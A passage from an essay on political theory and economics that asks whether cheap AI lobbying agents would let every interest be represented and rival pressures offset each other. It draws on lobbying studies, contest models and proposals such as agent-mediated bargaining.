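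Madison recognized that legislators can have a personal stake in the laws they vote on, and called them "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine". When they vote on private debts, the creditors and debtors among them are judging their own case. A senator who owns rented flats can still usually vote on the stove bill, as long as it affects all landlords alike.

Courts also have rules of evidence that let a judge exclude unreliable testimony, and each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. Legislative committees sometimes put witnesses under oath, but someone who sends a political text message doesn't face cross-examination, and American law rarely punishes false claims in political argument. Lawyers also have duties to the court. They may not knowingly lie to the judge, and in American courts they must disclose a binding precedent against their own side if the other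 side has missed it. A lobbyist who finds a study that undermines the client's case has no general duty to disclose it.

Finally, a court will appoint a lawyer for a defendant who faces prison and cannot pay for one, but nobody has a right to an appointed advocate in politics. Even in court this help is limited, and many American tenants face eviction without a lawyer. A legislature can also let a bill die without a decision, so the utility, which prefers the current law, can win by delaying the bill.

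The comparison with courts supports adversarial pluralism less than it first seems to, because advocates in court compete under a neutral authority and adversarial pluralism treats competition as a substitute for that authority. Voters are less like a judge than like jurors who can leave the room whenever they like, and many of them have a stake in the result.

### Experts and citizens' assemblies

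The main alternatives to rival advocates are neutral experts and deliberation among citizens. In the classic statement of the ideal behind expert rule, the journalist Walter Lippmann defined the public interest as what people would choose if they saw clearly, thought rationally and acted disinterestedly and benevolently. Many social scientists in the 1960s hoped to get closer to that ideal. *Realizing the public interest*, an essay looking back on the period, describes the hope that rationality and disinterest would count for more in policymaking than ideology and self-interest. A legislature might now hope for the same from an AI adviser that works for no particular interest.

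Pluralists doubt that anyone is neutral enough. Madison warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", and he distrusted any authority that did not depend on the people. Galston adds that rational people can disagree about what a policy will do and how much each result matters, so applying Lippmann's standard risks treating everyone who disagrees as confused. A pluralist would want to know who trained an AI adviser and who could retrain it.

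The pluralists are right about trade-offs, because no expert can tell the tenant how much extra rent cleaner air is worth. Their argument is weaker on questions of fact. The amount of nitrogen dioxide in a kitchen doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and an independent laboratory could measure it. A compromise between the utility's figure and the charity's could be wrong even if the two sides bargained fairly.

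Citizen deliberation asks ordinary people to make the decision, or at least to advise on it. A state might choose a hundred residents by lot, let them question witnesses about the stove bill and ask for their recommendation. Dahl came to favour participation by lot in 1970. Pluralists had earlier objected that politics takes time most people would rather spend on something else, and that small groups are dangerous. Madison thought that when a few citizens govern directly, a shared passion will often unite most of them and leave the minority unprotected. He also thought a very small representative body was easier for a few people to control.

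Madison's warning matters less for an assembly that only gives advice. People who object to the time it takes assume that participation is merely a burden, but critics such as Peter Bachrach replied, much as Lazar and Cuéllar do, that taking part can also make people more aware of their community. Somebody still has to choose the question and the witnesses, though, and a pluralist will want rival advocates present for those choices. This seems to me a reason to combine the methods, since advocates can testify before an assembly and experts can check the advocates' figures.

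### A defence of democracy under advanced AI

Whatever the right mix of methods is, it must also keep working once AI is much more capable. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy would remain the best way to run society even after AI had transformed the economy and people had settled space. They examine whether each of five standard arguments for democracy would still hold.

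One argument for democracy is that voting pools what many people know. Goldstein and Salib admit that this argument may weaken, because new technology could make individual predictions so accurate that voting adds less. They think three other arguments would survive. Leaders who need many supporters would still have reason to provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads and research. Elections would still let the rich make a believable promise to keep sharing wealth with the poor. And democracy would still help people with different values to compromise, which could matter more if AI systems came to have goals of their own.

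Their most useful argument here is that voters can correct errors without knowing in advance which policy is best. They only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think this would matter more in future, when policy will be more uncertain and long-lived rulers could entrench their mistakes. The argument requires less of citizens than premise 3 does, because a tenant who never followed the debate about stoves can still notice a rent increase. But the tenant also has to work out who caused it, and the utility's bot and the charity's bot will give different answers.

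Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison that *Gradual Disempowerment* makes between AI and oil. The theory of rentier states concerns income that comes from outside the domestic economy and that only a few citizens help to produce. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would need those citizens to keep production going and pay their taxes. If one company owned all of them, Goldstein and Salib think that voters could easily get the government to seize or heavily regulate the company. That seems too optimistic, because the company would fight back and might well supply the advocates that voters used to argue for the seizure.

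They give AI systems a limited role in politics. An AI system that had reflected on moral questions for the equivalent of millions of years could propose policies and defend them in public, but would have no special power to impose them. An AI system that serves a human principal might have no vote, since its vote would only duplicate the principal's. If such systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power would get the most votes. Denying them a vote would protect elections but would not limit lobbying. The utility's owners could not buy extra votes to outvote the stove bill's supporters, but they could still pay for a thousand more advocates to write to the senators who decide on the bill.

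## Does every interest get an advocate?

Cheap AI advocates may not make premise 1 true, because money isn't the only thing that keeps people out of lobbying. The tenant, for example, could always afford the postage for a letter. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a better explanation. Anyone who works for a shared interest gives their own time and money but gets only a small part of the benefit, and would get that part anyway if other people did the work. People who share an interest therefore often fail to act on it. This collective action problem is worst in large groups whose members each have little at stake.

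### A million households and five firms

Suppose a hypothetical rule would cost a million households $10 each and earn five firms $1.5 million each. The households would lose $10 million in total and the firms would gain $7.5 million, so the country would be $2.5 million worse off.

Suppose one household's letter lowers the chance of the rule passing by one in a million. The letter is then worth a millionth of $10, or a thousandth of a cent, to that household, so writing it doesn't pay even if it costs only one cent. One of the firms can spend $50,000 on lobbyists and raise the chance by ten percentage points. That is worth $150,000 to the firm on average, three times what it spent, so the firm would go ahead even if the other four contributed nothing.

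If every household wrote, the million one-cent letters would cost $10,000 and, assuming their effects added up, would save the households $10 million. But no household can make the others write, and each is better off leaving the writing to them.

A chatbot makes the letter cheaper but doesn't change this result. The total cost, including the household's time, would have to fall below a thousandth of a cent, which is what the letter is worth. For someone who earns $20 an hour, one second is worth more than half a cent, over 500 times as much, and just finding out that the rule exists takes longer than a second.

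A standing agent has a better chance of organising the households, because it can watch for such rules without taking up anyone's time. But an agent that served only one household would do the same sum and find that a letter would cost more in electricity than the household could expect to gain from it. The agents would have to pool their efforts, for example by each pledging five cents on condition that the others do too. A million pledges would raise $50,000, as much as the firm spent. If that money lowered the chance of the rule passing by ten points, each household would gain a dollar on average for its five cents.

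If the pledges needed only 900,000 households, each household would be tempted to let the others reach the target. Pooling would probably have to be the default setting, since most people leave defaults alone. That would give a lot of power to whoever chooses the default, often the company that supplies the agent. A household that never hears about the pledge is in the same position as the tenant whose proxy lobbies without telling them.

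### Which interests have lobbyists

Many people join campaigns for cleaner air, out of conviction or anger or because their friends have joined, although Olson's arithmetic suggests that almost nobody would. The best evidence on who lobbies comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue to cross their desk. These interviews, held between 1999 and 2002, produced 98 issues, and they followed each for about four years. They identified 2,221 advocates, about 40 per cent of them government officials, and sorted them into 214 sides, each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue.

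Citizen groups made up 26 per cent of the organisations that other participants named as major players, compared with 14 per cent for individual companies. But the average citizen group reported spending about $178,000 on lobbying, while the average company reported more than $1 million.

This money was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won about half the time. According to a summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

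One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together. In a campaign for AIDS drug funding, pharmaceutical companies paid $5,000 each towards the costs and activist groups paid $500 each. Groups on the same side win or lose together, so a poor group does as well as its rich allies. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues still say these mixed alliances are a large part of the explanation.

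Baumgartner and colleagues also found large gaps in resources between opposing sides on only 19 issues. The richer side won 11 of those, but 19 cases are too few to show whether a large advantage helps. It is safer to conclude that defending the current law is an advantage, because there was no change on 58 of the 98 issues in four years. If the five firms got their rule passed, the households would probably be stuck with it for some time.

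Not every interest had an advocate in the sample, which contained no campaign to raise the minimum wage or improve unemployment benefits. Companies, trade associations and professional groups made up 74 per cent of the organisations whose lobbyists named the issues. Crime was the public's greatest worry at the time, but the most common subject of lobbying was health policy, often matters such as payment rates that mainly concern the professions involved.

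The study began with issues that somebody was already lobbying on, so it could not count people without a lobbyist among the losers. Its finding about money applies to groups that have already organised. The lack of campaigns for the poor matters more for premise 1, and it is evidence that they often had no advocate of their own. Unions and health professionals sometimes spoke for them, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that liberal citizen groups mostly worked on other issues.

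### Do people without lobbyists still get a say?

Politicians want votes, so they might pay attention to people who never lobby. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, as The Journalist's Resource explains. They compared what the government did over the next four years with support among low-, middle- and high-income people and with the positions of 43 interest groups. They concluded that the affluent and business groups had substantial influence and that average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

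The finding became famous, and critics soon attacked it. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) questioned whether the data could support such a strong causal claim when the rich and the middle class mostly wanted the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that the two groups agreed more than 90 per cent of the time and that the rich won only a little more often when they disagreed, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016).

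Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people happen to want it too. This matters for human agency, since a tenant who gets cleaner air only because wealthy homeowners wanted it had no control over the result.

The most damaging criticism of Gilens's earlier work comes from Enns (2026). *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* re-examines an analysis in which Gilens kept only the policies on which income groups differed by more than ten points. Selecting policies this way can make an influential group look powerless, even though it seems a sensible way to find out who wins disagreements.

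Combining different kinds of proposals can hide the influence of the poor, an example of what statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that proposals the rich like more pass 40 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of the poor support them, and 50 per cent of the time when half of the poor do. Suppose also that proposals the poor like more pass 30 per cent of the time when half of the poor support them, and 40 per cent of the time when 70 per cent do. In both cases, more support from the poor makes a proposal more likely to pass. But if you combine equal numbers of proposals from all four groups, the pass rate is 40 per cent at every level of support among the poor, so they seem to have no influence.

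Enns also simulated a country in which rich and poor had equal influence, and found that Gilens's method showed almost none for the poor. But the correction doesn't prove that the poor are influential. In other simulations only one group had any influence, and the corrected method showed some for the other group too. The groups' opinions are too similar for these data to separate their influence.

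Enns found that support from the public as a whole and support from business both made a policy more likely to pass, with no statistically significant difference between their effects. Mass-membership groups had less than half the estimated effect of business groups. This fits the Sunlight Foundation's explanation in *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) that money on opposing sides mostly cancels out in total, while a small top tier of groups still tends to get its way.

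In a blog post about Enns's article, Gelman (2026) doubted that the correction changes the political picture much. The "affluent" in these studies are at the 90th percentile of income, which in 2022 meant a family earning about $155,000, such as two schoolteachers in California. The surveys don't measure billionaires' views, and Enns agreed with Gelman that the very rich probably have more influence.

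I think the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence is unsupported. I also think votes partly make up for the lack of a lobbyist, but only once an issue has come up. Pollsters tend to ask about proposals already under discussion, so these studies often miss issues that haven't come up yet, much as the lobbying research does.

### Agents that bargain

AI agents might be able to put new issues on the agenda by finding everyone a decision affects. In a personal essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, describes how this could work. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their differences privately if bargaining were easy. Bargaining is usually hard because thousands of people would have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose general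 rules instead.

In one of Krier's examples, a parent of a child with asthma has an agent that posts a price for diesel trucks to use the street, and a delivery company's agent decides whether to pay or reroute the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach a hospital, the residents' agents drop the price at once. In another example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name one price for all of them. This would solve Olson's problem, since nobody would have to call a meeting or persuade the neighbours to come.

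Under the scheme, the households could pay the firms to give up the invented rule. If each household paid $8, the firms would get $8 million, more than the $7.5 million they expected from the rule, and each household would be $2 better off than under the rule. If the households instead had a right not to bear the cost, the firms would have to offer them $10 million for a rule worth $7.5 million, so they wouldn't. The rule fails in both cases, but the households are $8 million poorer in the first.

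So a lot depends on who starts with which rights. Krier accepts this and would let existing law and democratic politics decide. Lobbying would therefore continue, and favourable starting rights would be the most valuable thing to lobby for.

People might also hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that homeowners who face a new building could each enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these figures into a single offer. Everyone would get the same payment, which is meant to stop people from gaining by exaggerating. But if everyone has to agree, the homeowner with the highest figure would set the payment and could gain by raising it. A further proposal, to tax people on the value they claim, would discourage this but would also make it expensive to be honest about how much they love their street.

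The scheme needs a strong state. Krier expects automated escrow to settle most deals, with software holding the money until both sides have done what they promised, and courts to enforce the rest. The state would also define property rights and ban actions too dangerous to price, such as making a pandemic virus. But no court can reliably hold the state itself to a bargain, since a legislature can make a deal with tenants one year and repeal it the next. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make such reversals politically damaging.

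On inequality, Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's and expects agents to become just as cheap. Until then, governments could give people vouchers for agents, much as they pay for public defenders, and each person could have an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. In the comments published by the Cosmos Institute, one reader objected that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced it. Another doubted that companies would find it worthwhile to bargain with every customer.

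Equal agents would not solve the deeper problem that prices depend on what people can afford. A poor parent might accept $5 to let the truck through when a rich one would refuse $500, even if both children would have the same asthma attack. Krier recognises this problem in the case of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because they need cash. Equal votes would help where they apply, but somebody has to decide which issues go to a vote and which to the market.

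### Better agents and more of them

The comparison with phones is also misleading because a billionaire has little use for a thousand phones but could use a thousand agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) divides unequal access into three parts. Availability is whether someone can get an agent and knows how to use it. Quality is how intelligent, fast and reliable the agent is, and which databases and other tools it can use. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

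These can change separately. The tenant's free agent might soon write as well as the utility's but have no access to the paid database that tracks amendments. A charity could make up for weaker agents by running several, although Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that extra similar agents add less and less. They also warn that people with few other sources of help will depend most on their agents, and so will suffer most when the service is poor or breaks down. If the tenant's agent fails on the day of the hearing, the tenant may have nobody else to call, whereas the utility has lawyers.

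Sharp and colleagues think well-funded groups could use large numbers of agents to overwhelm public consultations, but that agents could also draft proposals and run campaigns for groups that have never had staff. Their argument is mostly conceptual. They call for measurements that would show which is happening, such as how many agents people use at each income level and how much paid agents outperform free ones.

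They also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people have better ones. That would be enough for premise 1, but richer groups could still win by using more or better agents, which premise 2 covers.

A government that offered such agents would have to decide whether to run them or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues worry that a single provider would weaken competition and make it hard for people to switch. In politics there is also the risk of a conflict of interest, because the tenant would be using the government's agent to complain about the government. Public defenders face a similar conflict, but they owe a professional duty to their clients. Vouchers that people could spend with any provider seem safer to me, provided the providers are independent of one another.

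### People who cannot instruct an advocate

A voucher doesn't help people who can't instruct an agent, such as babies and people who haven't been born yet. Many foreigners could instruct one, but American legislators have little reason to listen to people who can't vote for them. All three groups appear in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, and in each case others spoke for them.

Health professionals advocated for babies when they pushed for insurance to cover newborn hearing tests. In 1999, after years of work, they won federal grants of roughly $150,000 each for 22 states. The babies did fairly well because their interests matched those of the professionals. Parents more often advocate for children, and mostly do it well, but their interests can differ from their children's too. A parent's AI agent might accept dirtier air in return for lower rent, and a child with asthma could not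 object.

A proposal to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs for people in Africa who could not afford treatment set the American pharmaceutical industry against human rights groups and AIDS activists. One of the activist groups, ACT UP, had no lobbyists and said it had no paid staff. ACT UP and its allies together still had less money than the industry's side, but the gap was much smaller than comparing ACT UP alone with the industry would suggest. AI agents could let such patients write to Congress themselves, in good English and in large numbers, but a senator's office might struggle to tell their letters from a foreign influence campaign.

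The side that spoke for future people was the most outmatched in the study. When Congress debated adding prescription drugs to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, huge coalitions fought for and against President Bush's plan. The Federation of American Hospitals joined neither and argued, without allies, for protecting the programme's long-term finances. Hospitals also had their own reason to care, since Medicare pays many of their bills.

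AI could make this kind of advocacy much cheaper without making it any more accountable. By Pitkin's standard, a representative has to respond to the wishes of the people represented, but nobody can ask future people what they want. Wales gives one public official, its Future Generations Commissioner, a legal duty to speak for them, and that official can at least be questioned and replaced. With AI advocates, anyone could claim the role. The utility could set one up for future customers who will want cheap gas, and the charity could do the same for future children who will want clean air, but neither group could object to what its advocate said.

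## Do rival pressures cancel out?

Even if every interest affected by the stove bill had an advocate, the side that pushed hardest might win. Premise 2 is that rival pressures offset each other rather than simply rewarding the better-equipped side. Economists often model this question as a contest, a game in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and nobody gets the effort back.

### A contest for $1 million

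The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known contest model in 1980. It works like a raffle in which each side buys as many tickets as it likes, and its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. Suppose the utility would gain $1 million if the stove bill failed, the charity values passing the bill at $1 million, and each ticket is a $2 message to a legislator. If the utility sends x messages and the charity sends y, the utility's chance of winning is x / (x + y).

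Each side should keep sending messages until one more is worth no more than the $2 it costs. If the utility sends x messages and its opponent sends y, an extra message raises the utility's chance of winning by about y / (x + y)². When both send n messages, this equals 1 / (4n), so with a $1 million prize the extra message is worth $1,000,000 / (4n). That is $2.50 at 100,000 messages each, so both sides send more, and $1.25 at 200,000 each, so both cut back. They settle at 125,000 each, where one more message is worth $2. Each side has then spent $250,000 for the same even chance it would have had if both had sent a single letter.

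Suppose AI cuts the cost of a message to two cents for both sides. Each side still spends $250,000, which now buys 12.5 million messages. The odds are still even, but the legislature has 25 million messages to deal with.

The result is very different if only the utility gets cheaper messages. If the utility pays 50 cents a message and the charity pays $2, the utility sends four times as many and wins 80 per cent of the time.

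| Cost per message (utility / charity) | Messages sent (utility / charity) | Spending by each side | Utility's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 / $2 | 125,000 / 125,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 2 cents / 2 cents | 12.5 million / 12.5 million | $250,000 | 50% |
| 50 cents / $2 | 320,000 / 80,000 | $160,000 | 80% |

When lobbying becomes equally cheap for both sides, they send more messages, but when it becomes cheaper for one side, that side becomes more likely to win. Spending is a poor guide to which has happened. In the unequal contest, both sides spend less than before, because the charity has less hope of winning and the utility has less need to try, so someone who looked only at the budgets would think the fight had calmed down. But the utility can now expect to gain $640,000 after costs and the charity $40,000, whereas each could expect $250,000 when their costs were equal.

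Officials can reduce the advantage of the side that sends more messages by giving less weight to volume. Suppose each side's chance of winning were proportional to the square root of the number of messages it sent, so that four times as many messages counted only twice as much. The utility, with its fourfold cost advantage, would then win two times in three instead of four times in five.

Even the equal contest supports premise 2 only in a narrow sense. The pressures offset each other, but the legislator then chooses at random, so a bad bill passes as often as a good one.

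### More rivals, and allies who hold back

Adding rivals makes the contest more wasteful. If N equal rivals each want the prize for themselves, as when companies compete for an exclusive licence, together they spend (N − 1) / N of its value. For a $1 million prize, that is $500,000 with two rivals, about $667,000 with three and $900,000 with ten. Each of the ten spends $90,000 for a one-in-ten chance of winning, an expected gain of only $10,000. If cheap AI advocates bring in more competitors, they could together spend most of the prize's value on lobbying for it.

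Adding allies may not strengthen a side if each ally decides alone how much to lobby. Suppose the utility faces ten charities that each value the bill at $100,000, so that both sides still have $1 million at stake and every message costs the same. Because of the collective action problem, each charity counts only its own $100,000 when it decides whether to send another message. Together they send no more than a single charity with $100,000 at stake would, and the utility wins ten times in eleven. Cheaper messages would not help them, because the utility's messages would get cheaper too. An agent that got the ten charities to pool their money would make the odds even again.

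### Wasteful policies meet more resistance

In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) argued that competition between lobbies tends to favour better policies. In the simplest case, one group seeks a subsidy and another pays the tax that funds it. Taxes and subsidies also destroy some value, for instance by leading people to work less or firms to make things that buyers don't much want, and economists call this loss the deadweight cost.

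Suppose a subsidy is worth $100 to the people who receive it and costs taxpayers $120. The two groups have almost equally strong reasons to lobby. If the subsidy were more wasteful and cost taxpayers $200, they would have twice as much at stake as the recipients. In Tullock's contest, when two sides have equal lobbying costs, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its stake. The taxpayers would therefore have a 55 per cent chance of defeating the first subsidy and a 67 per cent chance of defeating the second.

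Waste has the same effect in Becker's model, which is more general than a raffle. A higher deadweight cost leads to a smaller subsidy, and policies that raise efficiency are more likely to be adopted than those that lower it, according to the passages quoted in *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities* (2008). Becker also noted that subsidies waste less in the short run when an industry's equipment has no other use, since the industry can't expand or shrink much in response. Gas pipes are a good example, so his theory suggests that the utility could win some protection fairly easily, at least for a few years.

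This is only a tendency, because the result also depends on how many people are in each group and how efficiently each group turns its resources into pressure. In the example of the million households facing five firms, waste favours the households, but they may still exert almost no pressure. Egerod and Junk point out that, in the theory, a group's success depends on its opponent's characteristics as well as its own. AI would therefore help the public if it improved scattered groups' lobbying more than that of well-organised ones. If it did the opposite, wasteful subsidies would become easier to get.

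### When every interest bids

In *Protection For Sale*, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1992) modelled lobbying by industries that want tariffs as something closer to an auction than a raffle. Each organised industry tells the government how much it would contribute for each trade policy the government might choose. The government then picks the policy that gives it the best combination of contributions and public welfare. In this model, organised industries get protection at the expense of everyone who isn't bidding.

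If every interest is organised, the bids offset each other. The policymaker can collect from all of them, so they do best by choosing the policy with the greatest total value to everyone. Lefebvre and Martimort point out in *Reform for Sale* that the policy in this kind of model is efficient even if no rules limit what the policymaker may do. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for premise 2. But the groups may have to pay a great deal for a policy they could have had for nothing.

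To see why, suppose the gas utility and an electricity company each want a subsidy. Either subsidy would be worth $3 million to the company that got it and would cost the other $4 million, so the efficient policy is to have neither. Suppose also that the politician deciding the policy cares only about contributions. In equilibrium, each company offers $3 million for no subsidies and $6 million for a subsidy of its own. It can afford the higher offer because the subsidy would bring in the extra $3 million. The politician would get $6 million either way and chooses no subsidies. If the utility offered any less for no subsidies, the politician would take the electricity company's $6 million instead, and the utility would lose $4 million. So each company pays $3 million to keep a policy that both would have had for free if neither had lobbied.

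Unlike the effort in a contest, this money isn't wasted, since the politician can use it. But that also gives politicians a reason to demand it. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, describe models in which legislators threaten groups with regulation or harassing oversight unless they contribute, and collect large sums without changing policy much. If every interest had an AI advocate, such a legislator would have more people to threaten.

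Efficiency also depends on everyone taking part in the auction. In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000), Grossman and Helpman give the example of free trade agreements. An agreement can divert trade, so a country buys from its new partner what it used to buy more cheaply elsewhere. The partner's exporters gain and domestic firms lose little, so few lobbies object. An agreement that creates new trade is better for the country, but domestic firms fight it because it hurts them. The harmful agreement can therefore be easier to pass.

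Lefebvre and Martimort think the efficient result clearly doesn't match reality, partly because the standard model can't explain why some groups never lobby. In their model, groups can't see how hard the policymaker works for them, and they pay only when they get the result they want. Groups on the same side then rely on one another to pay, and those with less to gain may stay out. When opposing groups compete directly, the weaker one is more likely to drop out. So a bill may go unopposed because its opponents saw no point in fighting.

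Martimort's *When Olson Meets Dahl* traces part of the problem to what groups know about their members. Groups form efficiently and their competition reflects members' preferences perfectly if everyone knows what each member wants, but if members can hide how much they care, they free ride and the group loses influence. An AI agent that asked members what they would pay would have the same problem as Krier's bargaining scheme, since members could gain by lying. *Endogenous Lobby Formation and Endogenous Protection* finds that inequality matters too, with more unequal ownership of assets leading to more lobbies and usually to more protection for each.

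### Why is there so little money in politics?

In Tullock's contest, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize. Real interest groups spend far less. Tullock pointed out this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere and colleagues showed that it had lasted. American defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. One estimate they cite implies that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If money could buy policy at that price, other investors would have contributed too, yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the kind of fund through which companies make donations.

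Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on donations, roughly $3 billion in 1997 and 1998. These figures predate a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let companies and unions spend as much as they like on independent election advertising. But even the $5 billion now spent on federal lobbying each year is tiny compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion.

Ansolabehere and colleagues think donations buy little influence. They surveyed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress, and three out of four estimates showed either no statistically significant effect or one in the wrong direction. In their own analysis of House votes from 1978 to 1994, the effect of contributions disappeared once they allowed for each legislator's usual voting. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave about $115 on average. On this view, people donate much as they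 might give to charity, because they care about politics or a friend asked them to, and few expect a return.

If extra effort has little effect, AI advocacy is less of a threat than the basic contest suggests. Tullock's model can be changed to make the odds much less sensitive to effort, so that two equal sides together spend only half of one per cent of the prize. A fourfold cost advantage then raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to just 50.3 per cent. In that case, AI would greatly increase the number of messages but hardly change policy.

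One less reassuring explanation for low spending is free riding, where each firm waits for the others to pay. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, found that American trade barriers in 1983 broadly fit Grossman and Helpman's model, but only if the government cared many times more about public welfare than about contributions. Such a high weight on welfare is hard to reconcile with the harmful policies that special interests have bought cheaply. Gawande, in *Free Riding and Protection for Sale*, shows that free riding among firms can help explain the discrepancy. If free riding keeps industry spending low, AI that made it easier to pool money would help both industries and households to lobby.

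Before AI, lobbying may also have been too expensive for either side to start. Suppose the outcome depends on how many more messages one side sends than the other, and that the first extra message is worth $1, with each further one worth less. At $2 a message, neither side sends any. If AI cuts the cost to two cents, both have a reason to start. Lobbyists may also value the first million dollars more than the tenth. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson 2022) shows that this can lead contestants to spend too much on small prizes and too little on large ones.

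The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. It mostly concerns recorded votes, where a legislator's party and voters are watching, so it may not apply to an amendment that exempts rented flats, which might never get a recorded vote. If people do take part in politics for its own sake, AI could affect the two sides differently. A citizen who enjoys writing to a senator, or feels a duty to do it, gets less out of a letter that an agent sends, while a utility company wants the result and doesn't mind who writes.

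### Lobbyists mostly help their allies

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that rival lobbyists usually work with different legislators, rather than competing to influence the same one as contest models assume. Earlier research had repeatedly found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their aim is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators support more causes than they have time to work on. A lobbyist gives an ally research, drafting and information about how others will vote, which helps the ally get more done. The legislator isn't trading votes for this help, and the lobbyist has little reason to lie to someone with the same goal.

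Hall and Deardorff compare the help lobbyists give legislators to a matching grant, because legislators have to put in some of their own time to use it. Suppose a senator's aide works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on energy bills. A utility's AI advocate offers to draft an amendment and count likely votes, with the aide's help. Each hour on energy now achieves more, so the aide spends 15 hours on it. The extra five hours come from work on a bill about tenants' deposits, which makes less progress even though nobody lobbied against it. If the utility had instead handed over a speech that the aide was going to write anyway, the aide could have spent the time saved on the deposits bill.

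The utility and the charity are helping different senators, so their pressures on the stove bill don't cancel out in any one senator's mind. They may still offset each other in the chamber, but only if the allies on each side are about equally useful. Lobbyists favour allies who can get the most done, such as committee chairs, so a group with a friendly chair gains more from the same AI system than a group whose friends are new members. Rivals may also study different questions. In a model of niche lobbying, Lefebvre and Martimort find that groups end up specialising in different kinds of information although they would prefer to compete over the same kind. The utility might report on costs and the charity on lung health, with neither checking the other's work.

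According to Hall and Deardorff, lobbyists do try to persuade legislators when the legislator has no strong view, there will be a public vote, and the result is in doubt. Outside lobbying can affect all other legislators. In an example similar to the stove bill, they imagine the American Lung Association teaching parents how air pollution affects children with asthma. A senator who already supports clean air works harder for it, and a wavering one may change sides. A firm opponent still votes no but does less to block the bill, to avoid blame.

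On this theory, the value of the help AI lets lobbyists give matters more than the number of messages it lets them send. Cheap research and drafting would be most useful to groups that have never been able to afford them, and Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome like-minded groups that have no money to donate. But legislators' offices now have chatbots too, so a well-drafted amendment is less valuable to them than it used to be. It is still hard to find out from a chatbot which members are wavering and why. That knowledge comes from years of contacts, which favours established lobbyists. And if AI lets well-funded groups offer their allies far more help, legislators will spend more of their limited time on those groups' issues, even if no legislator does anything corrupt.

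### Could rivals agree to hold back?

In the equal contest, the utility and the charity would both be better off if they both sent fewer messages. If they agreed to send 10,000 each at $2 a message, the odds would stay even and each side would spend $20,000 instead of $250,000. But either side could gain by breaking the agreement while the other kept to it. The utility, for example, would do best by sending about 61,000 messages, which would give it an 86 per cent chance of winning and raise its expected gain after costs from $480,000 to about $737,000.

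Cheaper messages make cheating more tempting. At two cents each, the utility's best way to cheat is to send about 697,000 messages, which costs only $14,000 and gives it a 98.6 per cent chance of winning. An agreement can still last if the two sides will meet over many bills. Cheating at this price gains about $472,000 once, but if the deal then collapses, the cheat loses about $250,000 in every later fight, so two later fights would wipe out the gain. This works only if the other side notices the extra messages, which are fairly easy to count when they are letters to a committee but not when they are private texts to voters.

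Rivals have occasionally kept such a deal. In the 2012 race for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren each promised to pay a penalty to charity whenever an outside group advertised on their behalf. Outside groups largely stayed off television, but some sent leaflets by post instead, which the pledge did not cover. An agreement about AI messages could fail in the same way if it left out phone calls. Hausken (2016) found that when each side in a contest has several kinds of effort available, both may prefer to rule one kind out yet keep using it.

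Equal limits are hardest to agree on when one side has an advantage. If the utility pays 50 cents per message and the other side pays $2, the utility expects to gain $640,000 from open competition. An equal limit would give it an even chance, worth at most $500,000, so it would refuse. American presidential campaigns show the same problem. The Supreme Court has struck down compulsory spending limits but allows voluntary ones, which candidates accept in return for public money. Barack Obama turned the money down in 2008 because he could raise far more without it, and the system has mattered little since. A voluntary limit on AI advocacy would probably appeal most to the side that was already losing.

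## Can a decision-maker learn the truth from biased advocates?

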